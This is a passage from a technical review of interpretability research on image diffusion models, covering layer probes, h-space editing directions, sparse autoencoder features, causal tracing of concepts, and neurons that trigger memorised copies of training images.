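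*We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the information readable from a model's activations can differ from the information the model uses. Meng and colleagues trained diffusion transformers under matched conditions and tested how well each layer's activations could be used to match corresponding parts of objects across photographs. Matching improved up to the middle layers and then declined. They argue that the network builds a high-level representation of the scene as a by-product of predicting its training target, and that the later layers add information needed for that prediction, which obscures the high-level representation without erasing it. The usual explanation is that the representation moves from coarse to fine detail.

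The researchers tested this by switching off the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process patches one at a time. Switching off MLPs in the early layers improved matching, but it also raised the prediction error from 0.3852 to 0.4176, so the model had been using their output. Switching off the same number in the middle layers raised the error to 0.4255 and made matching worse. A change in the probe score is therefore a poor guide to what the model needs. The matching test involved no fitting, so unrelated signals could easily disturb it, whereas a fitted linear probe can ignore some of those signals.

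The best layer to probe also depends on what the model is trained to predict. Models that predict a mixture of noise and image, as rectified flow models do, began forming the high-level representation in later layers than models that predict only the noise or only the image.

### Directions at the U-Net's bottleneck

Researchers can also look directly for changes to activations that alter the picture in a consistent way, without first fitting a probe. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, found such changes at the U-Net's bottleneck. They called the activations there "h-space", a term the Cardiff review uses more broadly.

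Their method adds a shift Δh to the bottleneck at each early denoising step. The sampler they used builds the next image from two terms, the current estimate of the clean image and a portion of the estimated noise:

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1}·x̂_0(Δh) + √(1−ᾱ_{t−1})·ε_θ(x_t, t)

Only the first term uses the shifted network. If both did, the effects would nearly cancel. In the middle of a 1,000-step schedule, where ᾱ = 0.25, raising the noise estimate by 0.1 lowers the first term by about 0.0869 and raises the second by about 0.0865. Shifting only the first term keeps the whole 0.0869. This asymmetry helps but is not essential. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, shifted both terms and could still edit faces, though less strongly. The cancellation argument covers a single step, and small differences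 can build up over many steps.

Kwon and colleagues found the shift for a smile using CLIP, a separate network that measures how well images match text. They trained the shift to change the picture in the way that "smiling face" differs from "face", and penalised other differences from the original. This penalty is one reason the edit mostly affects one attribute. Another is that the bottleneck holds a very coarse version of the picture, with 8 × 8 locations in the face model that Haas and colleagues studied, while skip connections carry finer detail around it. When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two generated faces, attributes such as gender also swapped, but each image kept its background.

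A shift found on one face had much the same effect on others. Doubling a shift strengthened its effect, reversing a smile shift removed the smile, and adding two shifts changed two attributes. Most of this evidence is example pictures. In a study with 80 participants, about 95 per cent of overall preferences for common face edits favoured this method over one that retrains the whole model. However, the participants judged quality and naturalness, not whether every other attribute had stayed the same.

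Haas and colleagues measured that directly. They obtained directions by averaging the bottleneck activations of faces with an attribute, such as glasses, and subtracting the average for faces without it. These directions were badly entangled, meaning that each affected several attributes. To separate them, the team removed the part of one direction that lies along another:

v_new = v_1 − (⟨v_1, v_2⟩ / ‖v_2‖²)·v_2

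If v_1 is (3, 2) and v_2 is (0, 1), the new direction is (3, 0), which has no component along v_2. The table shows how much each edit changed CLIP's score for five attributes.

| Direction | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, original | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Glasses, separated | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Age, original | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
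| Age, separated | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Hat, original | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Hat, separated | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.44 |

The original glasses direction changed apparent age more than twice as much as it changed glasses, probably because older people in the training photographs wear glasses more often. Separating the directions worked well for hats, but for glasses it reduced the effect on age and gender while making an unwanted hat more likely, and the age direction still added glasses. Two directions can be at right angles and still affect the same attribute, because the rest of the network is nonlinear. CLIP is also an imperfect measure. *ELROND* (2026) shows that steps of equal size for a diffusion model can be unequal for CLIP, so some of the apparent entanglement may come from the measurement.

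The method works best on narrow subjects. Haas and colleagues found that directions discovered without labels were less interpretable for churches and bedrooms than for aligned faces. *SCALEX* (2025) describes bottleneck activations in latent diffusion models as noisy and highly dependent on the denoising step. It gets more stable activations from a model adapted to produce the final image in one pass.

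### Is there an equivalent in diffusion transformers?

Diffusion transformers have no bottleneck, and *Where and How to Perturb* (2025) notes that without the U-Net's coarse-to-fine structure, it is less clear which of their layers hold high-level information.

The nearest equivalent to h-space editing in transformers is *FluxSpace* (2024), which edits images by changing the outputs of attention layers. It runs a layer once with an editing prompt, such as "smile", and once with an empty prompt. It keeps only the part of the first output that is at right angles to the second, and adds a scaled amount of that part to the layer's output. Like an h-space shift, this gives an adjustable edit without retraining. But FluxSpace computes a direction for each image from the image in progress and the editing prompt, whereas a single h-space shift works on many images.

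Other studies find that meaning is concentrated in a few dimensions rather than in a particular layer. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) disrupts channels with very large activations and transfers them between images, and reports that a small number of these channels carry most of the semantic information in the transformers it examines. In *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the vectors specifying different ImageNet categories had a cosine similarity above 99 per cent, and that removing up to two-thirds of the dimensions had little effect on image quality. These findings suggest where an editing direction might be, but they are not themselves reusable directions like those Kwon and colleagues found.

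### Shadows, perspective, counting and attributes

A network can represent depth and still get the geometry wrong. In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) collected generated pictures that had fooled simple detectors, then trained three classifiers on geometric information alone. One used the perspective field, one used detected lines, and one used the relations between objects and their shadows. All three reliably identified the generated pictures.

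This is compatible with the results of the depth probes, the best of which came from a 16 × 16 grid in which each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. That resolution is enough to place a bed in front of a wall, but not to establish that the bed's edges converge correctly or that its shadow falls away from the lamp. Shadows need a separate probe, and *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (2023) includes one, along with probes for material, support and occlusion.

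Geometry is still a weakness of image models. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) found that garbled text and geometric artefacts were the two most common visible faults in every model it tested. Gemini 3 Pro Image produced 12 geometric artefacts and 9 miscounts over 48 prompts.

Image models quickly become less accurate at producing the requested number of objects as that number rises. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Text-to-Image Models for Generating Visual Representations* (2026), which tests pictures for teaching arithmetic, the accuracy of several of the stronger models fell from around 50 per cent with 1 to 5 objects to 20 to 25 per cent with 6 to 10. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) gave FLUX.2 [klein] the same starting noise with different number words. Requests for larger numbers still tended to produce more objects between 12 and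 25, but this relationship broke down at 30. These measurements are uncertain because automatic counters are also less reliable on crowded pictures. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026) found that one automatic checker scored a set of 2,280 images about four to six percentage points higher than people did.

Binding errors occur when a model draws the right objects and attributes but combines them wrongly, such as drawing a red house and a blue car when the prompt asked for a blue house and a red car. One possible source is the text encoder, which processes the prompt before the image network runs. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) compared Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP's text encoder, with Sana, which uses the language model Gemma. Adding position information to the prompt improved colour binding about three times as much in Sana as in Stable Diffusion. The suggested explanation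 is that CLIP's encoding poorly preserves which attribute belongs to which object.

Learned associations also affect how models match colours to objects. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) uses diffusion models to choose between captions for an existing picture, by checking which one lets the model reconstruct the picture most accurately. When the picture showed a carrot and an aubergine in their normal colours and the question was about the carrot's colour, the reconstruction error fell mainly on the aubergine. The word "carrot" already implied orange, so a caption that gave the colour to the wrong vegetable could still score well. When the experimenters swapped the vegetables' colours, the error moved to the carrot. A model can therefore appear to bind colours correctly when it is only reproducing typical ones, so unusual combinations are a better test. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur,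 Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced how features influence one another inside a transformer with joint attention and identified candidate binding mechanisms that interventions can test.

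## Can a model's activations be split into features that people can name and adjust?

A probe can find only properties that a researcher thought to label, and the editing directions that Haas and colleagues extracted often changed several attributes at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, from many activations, and each activation can be approximated by adding a few of these features together. Researchers then look at the images where each feature is active, try to name it, and adjust it to see what happens.

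### Why one neuron responds to several things

Many of the network's neurons, which are the individual numbers in an activation, respond to several unrelated things, so we can't simply name each one. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by using a direction for each property instead of a neuron. A space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) cites a theorem that d dimensions can hold at least exp(dε²/8) directions of length 1 whose dot products are no larger than ε. For d = 1,280, the width of the activations studied in the paper, and ε = 0.3, the bound is about 1.8 million directions.

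Directions that are not exactly at right angles overlap, so the properties they represent interfere with each other. This does little harm when only a few properties are present at once, as in most pictures.

Suppose two neurons represent three properties as directions, with "dog" at (1, 0), "brick" at (0, 1) and "party lights" at (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to dogs and party lights, and the second to bricks and party lights, so neither neuron has a single meaning even though each direction represents one property.

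### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list of scores s, and a decoder, which turns the scores back into an approximation h′:

s = σ(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_act)

h′ = W_dec·s + b_pre

The matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_pre and b_act are learned during training. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the feature's score measures how strongly it is active. The function σ sets most scores to zero. Unlike the autoencoder in a latent diffusion model, an SAE expands its input. Surkov and colleagues turn 1,280 numbers into 5,120 scores, nearly all of them zero.

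Ideally, training would minimise

L = ‖h − h′‖² + λ‖s‖₀

where ‖s‖₀ is the number of scores that are not zero and λ sets how much each one costs. Training works by small adjustments, though, and a small adjustment rarely changes a count. One solution is an L1 penalty, which replaces the count with the sum of the sizes of the scores. The other is TopK, which keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. With an L1 penalty, the number of active features can vary from one activation to the next. With TopK, the designer sets a maximum in advance.

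Take the activation (3, 1) and the three directions above. With no offsets, and with the directions themselves as encoder weights, the scores are:

- dog: 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3
- brick: 0 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 1
- party lights: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

TopK with k = 1 keeps only the dog score, so the decoder returns (3, 0). The activation has a squared length of 10 and the reconstruction has a squared length of 9, so the reconstruction captures 90 per cent of the squared length. An L1 penalty would also shrink the remaining score. With λ = 1 and only the dog feature available, the loss is (3 − s)² + 1 + s, which is lowest at s = 2.5.

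If two features may be active, the activation can be written exactly as either 3 × dog + 1 × brick or 2.25 × dog + 1.25 × party lights. Even if the picture shows a brick wall, an L1 penalty favours the party lights, because those scores add up to 3.5 instead of 4. Reconstructing an activation accurately therefore doesn't prove that the features are the ones the network uses.

### Features in a fast text-to-image model

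Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) that can produce a picture in one to four steps. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention, and they chose the four that seemed to affect the picture most. For each block, they recorded the update (output minus input) at every cell of a 16 × 16 grid while the model generated a one-step picture for each of 1.5 million prompts. This gave 384 million training vectors per block.

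One way to test whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are more specific than neurons is to measure how similar the pictures that strongly activate each one are to one another. The average CLIP similarity was 0.70 to 0.76 for SAE features, depending on the block, and 0.65 to 0.67 for neurons. Random pictures scored 0.57, and pictures from the same prompt scored 0.89. The features were only moderately more specific than neurons, and barely so in the U-Net's middle block.

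Some features have no obvious counterpart in a prompt. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* describes one that responds to compositions running from the top left to the bottom right, whatever objects they contain.

Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the block's update at chosen locations. Surkov and colleagues add it to the original update, not to the SAE's reconstruction, so the update keeps anything the SAE failed to capture. Subtracting the direction weakens the feature, and *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) uses SAEs to erase concepts.

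The features also worked in settings the SAEs were not trained on. They explained much of the variation in activations when SDXL Turbo took four steps and when the original SDXL took 20. The transformer FLUX Schnell needed its own SAE, trained on one-step generation. That SAE's features also worked in FLUX dev over 25 steps, though the evidence is a set of example pictures.

The original SDXL uses classifier-free guidance, which combines noise estimates from a run with the prompt and a run without it, so the effect of steering depends on which run is changed. Suppose a feature shifts a run's noise estimate by δ. Adding the feature to both runs shifts the guided estimate by δ. Adding it only to the run with the prompt gives a shift of s·δ, where s is now the guidance scale. Adding it there and subtracting it from the other run gives (2s − 1)·δ. At a scale of 4, these shifts are δ, 4δ and 7δ.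 The calculation is rough because a feature may have different effects in the two runs, but it fits the results for a tiger-texture feature. Adding that feature to both runs produced no visible stripes, even at twice the strength, and adding it to one run while subtracting it from the other worked best.

### What different blocks contribute

Surkov and colleagues found that the blocks have different roles. Switching off one block in the shrinking half of the U-Net (down.2.1) changed the layout of the whole scene, including the size and orientation of objects. In the enlarging half, one block (up.0.0) added local details and the next (up.0.1) added most of the colour and texture. The middle block (mid.0) had subtle effects that the researchers found hard to describe.

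They supported these descriptions by changing the strength of features and measuring how much the pixels changed, on a scale from 0 to 765. At the most negative setting, features in the colour and texture block changed the area where they were active by 125.0 and the area where they were inactive by 26.8. For the layout block, the figures were 148.2 and 116.0, so its features affected most of the picture. (The table's caption gives the two areas in the opposite order, but the text explains that the effect is stronger inside the active area.)

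### Testing edits with RIEBench

Surkov and colleagues also built a benchmark, RIEBench, to test whether features can transfer a visual property from one picture to another. Each test uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny", and proceeds as follows:

1. Generate both pictures from the same noise, and have a segmentation network outline the pig and the bunny.
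2. Calculate each feature's share of the total activation inside each outline, and subtract the bunny share from the pig share. A feature with 5 per cent in the pig and 1 per cent in the bunny scores 0.04.
3. Generate the bunny again while adding the highest-scoring features and subtracting the lowest-scoring ones.
4. Use CLIP to measure how well the result matches the pig prompt, and use LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to a person, to measure how far it has moved from the original bunny.

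The benchmark contains 296 pairs of prompts. The last column of the table shows which block supplied the most features for each kind of edit.

| Edit | Pairs | Main source of features |
|---|---|---|
| Change an object | 36 | Detail block |
| Add an object | 27 | Detail block |
| Delete an object | 43 | Detail block |
| Change content, such as an expression | 21 | Detail block |
| Change pose | 20 | Detail block |
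| Change colour | 30 | Colour and texture block |
| Change material | 26 | Colour and texture block |
| Change background | 46 | Colour and texture block |
| Change style | 47 | Colour and texture block |

For the same amount of change to the original picture, edits made with SAE features matched the new prompt better than edits made with neurons in eight of the nine categories. They also beat a simpler method that transfers the whole difference in activations without dividing it into features. The exception was deletion, where the unwanted object often reappeared somewhere else.

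The simpler method was still highly effective, and the SAE results approached it as more features were transferred. The main advantage of features is therefore finer control over how much to transfer. Few of the chosen features came from the layout block, even though it had strong effects when the researchers steered it by hand. This is possibly because the paired pictures started from the same noise and similar prompts, so they already had similar layouts.

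Surkov and colleagues inspected the first 50 pairs in each category of RIEBench and kept only those in which both pictures matched their prompts and the outlines were correct. The benchmark therefore measures control over pictures that the model had already generated correctly, and it provides little evidence about whether steering can correct a model's mistakes.

### When features can change the picture

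In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied timing by training separate SAEs on activations from the beginning, middle and end of generation. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps per picture.

The researchers named the features automatically. They used other networks to label and outline the objects in pictures generated from 40,000 prompts. A feature received an object's name if its active area and the object's outline had an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. The researchers then used the names to predict the layout of new pictures. At each location, they took the names of the most active features and measured how close in meaning these names were to each noun in the prompt.

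At the first step, features from the U-Net's bottleneck predicted the outlines of objects with an average IoU of about 0.26, while the model's estimate of the clean image showed nothing recognisable. The overlap is modest, and a shuffled-label control would make it easier to interpret. Still, this is evidence of layout at an earlier step than Chen and colleagues found with their probes, which was step 5 of 15. Accuracy improved little after the halfway point.

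Tinaz and colleagues then steered the features at the bottleneck. In one test, they tried to move an object into a chosen quarter of the picture by strengthening its features there and weakening them elsewhere. In the other, they strengthened a single feature everywhere to change the overall style, for example to a cartoon or a painting. They counted a style edit as successful if it increased the CLIP similarity between the picture and the feature's name by any amount.

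| Stage of generation | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit successful | Average gain in CLIP similarity | Visible change (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

An object would land in the right quarter 25 per cent of the time by chance, so moving objects worked well only in the early stage. Style edits at that stage mostly rearranged the scene without giving it the intended look. By the middle stage, the layout was largely fixed. When the researchers tried to move a large book to the top left, the model turned a teacup there into a book and left the original book where it was.

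The 78 per cent success rate for late style edits is misleading. A random change might increase CLIP similarity about half the time, and these edits produced only minor differences in texture. (The text of the paper swaps the early and late success rates for style, but the table has them in the right order.)

The comparison doesn't completely isolate timing. For moving objects, the researchers set the strength to 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. The late stage also covered half as much of the process as each of the others. The researchers suspect that early edits needed so much strength because skip connections and the run without a prompt carry information around the edited features. Despite these differences, the results suggest that steering to correct a bad layout should happen near the start, before the problem is visible in the picture.

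### Differences between U-Nets and transformers

Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram compared features across layers, denoising steps and architectures in *Revelio*. They passed real photographs through several diffusion models with an empty prompt, averaged the activations over all spatial locations, then trained sparse autoencoders on the averages. To judge how specific a feature was, they took the ten photographs that activated it most and calculated the standard deviation of their class labels. A lower standard deviation means the photographs came from more similar classes.

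The most specific layer depended on the photographs. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a collection of cat and dog breeds, it was a layer in the enlarging half of the U-Net, which scored 8.59 against 9.48 for the bottleneck (lower is more specific). For Caltech-101, which has more varied objects, the bottleneck scored 9.35 and the same later layer 21.33. Telling two breeds apart takes finer detail than telling an elephant from a sailing ship, which takes only a rough shape.

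The best denoising step also varied. On a scale where 0 is a clean image and 1,000 is pure noise, features for pet breeds were most specific at step 25, and features for Caltech-101 were most specific at step 200. Both were less specific at step 500.

The measure has a weakness, because class numbers are arbitrary. A feature that responds to breeds 3 and 4 gets a better score than one that responds to breeds 3 and 30. If the 37 breeds are numbered 1 to 37, ten photographs chosen at random would score about 10, so 8.59 is only a small improvement. Stronger evidence comes from classifiers that Kim and colleagues trained on the same activations, which identified the breed correctly 70.0 per cent of the time from the bottleneck and 88.6 per cent from the later layer.

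In a diffusion transformer, the middle layers were the most specific, and a classifier trained on one of them also reached 88.6 per cent. The U-Net's bottleneck had features for photographs with similar poses or arrangements, but Kim and colleagues found no such features in the transformer. They also found that the three largest patterns of variation in the activations followed the outlines of objects in the U-Net but not in the transformer. Another transformer, FLUX.1, does contain information about position, since ConceptAttention could locate objects in it accurately. The information may lie outside those three patterns, or it may differ between the two transformers.

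*TIDE* deals with another difficulty, which is that the typical size and spread of activations change as the noise disappears. One SAE has to cover every step, so the method first adjusts each activation x according to the denoising step t:

x_mod = x·(1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

The researchers trained an SAE for each of the 28 layers of the transformer PixArt. On new images, the adjustment reduced the average squared reconstruction error from 0.0126 to 0.0102. The cosine similarity between original and reconstruction, which measures how closely their directions match, rose only slightly, from 0.962 to 0.964.

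Some of the resulting features responded to spatial properties such as "near", "far" and "shadow", and others to objects or their parts, such as an eagle or its beak. The *TIDE* preprint also reports that the active features changed most abruptly when contours appeared during generation. This fits the idea that pictures develop from coarse to fine over the denoising steps. It doesn't contradict Meng and colleagues, who objected to describing the transformer's successive layers that way.

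The reconstruction may be close partly because many features can be active at once. The default SAE has 73,728 features and a sparsity of 5 per cent. If sparsity here means the share of features allowed to be active, each image patch could use nearly 3,700 at once, far too many for a person to read as an explanation. The SAEs that Surkov and colleagues trained used between 5 and 160 features at once.

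### Dead, split and merged features

Some features never activate, so they take up space in the dictionary without explaining anything. Most figures on these dead features come from language models. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that up to 90 per cent of features can die during training without countermeasures. It describes one SAE in which about 65 per cent of 34 million features were dead, and another in which 7 per cent of 16 million were.

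A common remedy for dead features is to add a loss term that trains inactive features to reconstruct what the active ones missed. Surkov and colleagues used this term and ended up with no dead features. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that even SAEs with low reconstruction error can leave much of their dictionary unused.

Features can also split or merge. A larger dictionary may divide a "dog" feature into several breeds, and a smaller one may combine properties that usually occur together. If fur and paws nearly always appear in the same places, one feature for both uses only one of the k available slots. Tinaz and colleagues often saw several features active over the same area, such as the food in a bowl. They suggested that each feature might describe a different aspect of the area, like "food" or "round".

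Because features can split or merge, two SAEs trained on the same network can divide its activations differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares SAEs that differ in their random starting point. It matches each feature with one from the other SAE, and also tests whether a combination of up to eight features from that SAE can replace it. If a feature exists in one SAE but appears only as a combination in another, it may not be a basic unit of the network's computation.

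### Names that fit only the strongest examples

People usually name a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most, but the name may not describe its weaker activations. Surkov and colleagues tested captions for features in the layout block. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, had written the captions, such as "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs", after seeing pictures with a range of activation strengths. For each caption, the researchers generated pictures from 100 prompts close to it in meaning. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60 per cent of the pictures, compared with 6 per cent for a random baseline. It covered more than 30 per cent of the image area in only 27 per cent of the pictures.

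The captions are therefore informative but unreliable as a detector. A monitoring system that relied on a feature's name to find every picture with a certain property could miss many of them. Some of the misses may instead be cases where the model ignored the prompt. For the other three blocks, the captions were too poor to use.

Adjusting a feature doesn't always have the effect its name suggests. In the detail block, one feature was most active on pavilions and another on the right-hand side of pictures, but strengthening or weakening them did not change the picture as expected. Tinaz and colleagues also found features that were active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed. They suspect that the SAE uses these to reduce its error when it has no more meaningful features to learn.

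Features can appear meaningful even when their directions are random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs on a language model with SAEs whose feature directions stayed random. The random directions explained 43 per cent of the variance, and the trained ones 85 per cent. But when a classifier had to recognise a property from a single feature, the scores were much closer, at 0.669 for the random SAEs and 0.721 for the trained ones. In the image encoder CLIP, the pictures that activated trained features were not always clearly more coherent than those that activated random features.

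### The part left unexplained

SAEs of diffusion models leave out a good deal of each activation. With k = 10 and 5,120 features, Surkov and colleagues' SAEs explained between 58.8 and 73.7 per cent of the variance, depending on the block. Doubling k raised this to between 66.5 and 78.8 per cent. Tinaz and colleagues' SAEs explained between 36 and 78 per cent.

Researchers can test whether the missing part matters by replacing the original activation with the reconstruction and letting the model finish the picture. *TIDE* reports that the damage depended on the layer. Inserting the reconstruction at the fourth of PixArt's 28 blocks raised FID from 7.30 to 10.49 and reduced the score for following complex prompts from 0.412 to 0.141. At the last block, FID was almost unchanged at 7.34, but the prompt score still fell to 0.349.

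FLUX dev showed a similar pattern. FID rose only from 10.09 to 10.13, so the pictures as a group looked nearly as realistic as before, but the score for giving objects the requested colours fell from 0.612 to 0.549. The features therefore missed some of the information in the activation that the model needs to match colours to objects. If a prompt asks for a blue house and the picture shows a red one, searching the named features may not reveal the cause.

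## Is a concept or a memorised picture stored in one place in the network?

Developers sometimes need a trained model to stop producing something, such as a living artist's style or a copy of a training photograph. Training a new model without the unwanted images is expensive. If the style or photograph depended on a small, identifiable part of the network, a developer could change only that part. Localisation is the claim that such a part exists. Researchers test it by intervening on components and checking whether the concept or picture disappears.

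### Causal tracing

Causal tracing damages a run of the model, repairs one component at a time, and records which repairs bring the picture back. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted the method from research on language models. For a caption such as "A dog in the style of van gogh", it works as follows:

1. Generate the picture normally and save the activations of every layer.
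2. Add random noise to the vectors for "van gogh" and generate again, so that the picture loses the style.
3. Repeat the damaged run, but at every denoising step replace one layer's activations with those saved from the normal run.
4. Use CLIP to score how well the new picture matches the original caption.
5. Do the same for every other layer.

A layer's effect is |S_restored − S_damaged|, where S is the CLIP score. If the damage lowers the score from 0.30 to 0.20 and restoring one layer raises it to 0.28, that layer has an effect of 0.08. To set the cut-off score for a recovery, the researchers asked people to judge restored pictures for ten prompts per attribute.

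The tracing experiments in Stable Diffusion covered objects, styles, colours and actions. They did not cover counting or viewpoint because the undamaged model often got these wrong, so there was no correct output to restore.

In the U-Net, the layers that could restore an attribute were scattered, with more of them in the upsampling half, and they differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer could restore style but not objects, colours or actions, while a cross-attention layer in the middle block could restore only actions. In the CLIP text encoder, by contrast, only one state could restore the picture, whatever the attribute. This was the output of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject (for example, "gogh").

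The team used this result to edit the model. They changed a single matrix W in that layer so that it would treat one phrase like another, by minimising

Σ_i ‖W·k_i − v_i‖² + λ‖W − W_0‖²

Here k_i is what the matrix receives for the unwanted phrase, v_i is what it should produce instead, and W_0 is the original matrix. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the new matrix close to the old one. With single numbers instead of matrices, let W_0 = 1, k = 2 and v = 0. The best W is then λ/(λ + 4). For λ = 1, W is 0.2 and the output for the phrase falls from 2 to 0.4. For λ = 4, W is 0.5 and the output falls only to 1.

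This edit takes less than a second. In one test, it changed the person the model drew as US president from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. The CLIP score for the old answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The same kind of edit in the text encoder's other self-attention layers did not have the intended effect, which is good evidence that the traced layer matters.

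Restoring a layer's activation can show that it carries enough information to bring the style back, but this is weaker evidence that the layer stores the knowledge, because other parts of the network can use that information. The text encoder doesn't generate the image, so whatever allows the model to produce Van Gogh's brushstrokes must lie at least partly in the U-Net, and the edit leaves all of the U-Net's weights unchanged.

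*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that transformers can represent the same information in many components, which also complicates the results. A layer that cannot restore a picture by itself may still contribute to it, and disabling a layer may have little effect because other layers compensate.

### Where the prompt takes effect in newer models

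The single state in the text encoder exists only in some models. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found it again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in Stable Diffusion XL, which combines two text encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses the language model T5. They concluded that it occurs only when a CLIP encoder is the only text encoder. The U-Nets also differed, with about 5 per cent of the layers in Stable Diffusion XL able to restore an attribute and no layer in DeepFloyd having a strong effect.

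The team therefore tried another intervention, LocoGen. It gives most of the cross-attention layers the full prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and gives a few neighbouring layers a prompt that leaves out the artist. If the style disappears, those few layers control it. LocoGen tries every run of m neighbouring layers and looks for the smallest m that works. Testing only neighbours keeps the search manageable, because the 70 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion XL contain 68 runs of three neighbours but 54,740 possible sets of three. However, the search would miss a set of controlling layers that are far apart.

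In Stable Diffusion 1.5, layers 8 and 9 controlled style, and layers 6 and 7 controlled objects and facts. In Stable Diffusion XL, three layers starting at layer 45 controlled style, and five starting at layer 15 controlled objects. OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained further on other pictures, had the same controlling layers as the original, so the locations seem to depend more on the architecture than on the later training. In DeepFloyd, however, the controlling layers changed with the prompt. For example, facts about the British monarch and the US president depended on different layers.

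These results are compatible with the earlier finding that knowledge is scattered across the U-Net, because the two methods measure different things. Causal tracing tests whether one layer's activations are enough to recover an attribute. LocoGen finds the layers that must receive the prompt's words for the attribute to appear. The words "Van Gogh" can enter through a few layers even if many others are needed to produce the style.

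For diffusion transformers, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, first rank the blocks by how much the relevant words contribute to the image patches:

contribution = ‖Σ_heads (attention weight × value × output matrix)‖

This measure includes the value vectors, which an attention heatmap leaves out. The researchers then test the ranking by generating "the Batman walking through a desert" while giving the highest-ranked blocks "a character walking through a desert" instead. A vision-language model checks whether Batman still appears in the image.

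How concentrated the knowledge was depended on the model and the subject. It was concentrated in a narrow set of blocks in SANA and more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX, withholding the words from the top blocks removed copyrighted characters, famous places and celebrities much more effectively than animals. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to remove the styles of about 80 per cent of the artists tested, but Picasso's style typically took six to eight and Van Gogh's about twelve.

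Zarei and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the selected blocks to remove a concept disturbed unrelated content less than fine-tuning every block, and took less memory and time. However, their method for selecting blocks also identifies where a prompt's words affect the picture, which might not be where the network stores everything it needs to draw Batman.

### Neurons that trigger copying

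Memorised pictures test localisation more clearly than styles do, because there is one exact image to look for. They also matter more for privacy and copyright, since the image might be a private photograph or, in a medical model, a patient's scan. Researchers distinguish verbatim memorisation, where the model reproduces a training image almost pixel for pixel, from template memorisation, where it reproduces the composition or an object but varies other details.

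In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the neurons responsible for memorised pictures, using 500 prompts known to trigger copying. With such a prompt, the model heads towards the same picture whatever the starting noise. The researchers could measure this after one denoising step, without generating a full picture for every test, by comparing the network's noise estimates from different starting points.

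Their method, NeMo, looks at the value layers of cross-attention, which pass on the content of the prompt. It first compares each neuron's activation a with its mean μ and standard deviation σ on ordinary prompts:

z = (a − μ)/σ

A neuron whose activation averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2 and rises to 2.2 for a memorised prompt has a z-score of 6. NeMo switches off neurons with z-scores above 5 or below -5, and gradually lowers this threshold until the signs of copying disappear. If necessary, it also switches off the most active neurons in each layer. It then switches the neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then individually, and keeps off only those whose return would bring the copying back. For verbatim copies, this second stage reduced the median number of neurons switched off from 26.5 to 4.

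Two-thirds of the verbatim copies depended on five or fewer neurons, and 28 prompts depended on just one. Two neurons in the first value layer, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17 per cent of the verbatim copies. Template copies involved a median of 21 neurons, and about a third of them involved 50 or more.

Switching off the neurons that NeMo found reduced the typical similarity between a verbatim copy and its training image from 0.83 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80, so the effect was specific to those neurons. The pictures still matched their prompts about as well as before, and overall image quality hardly changed even with 750 neurons off.

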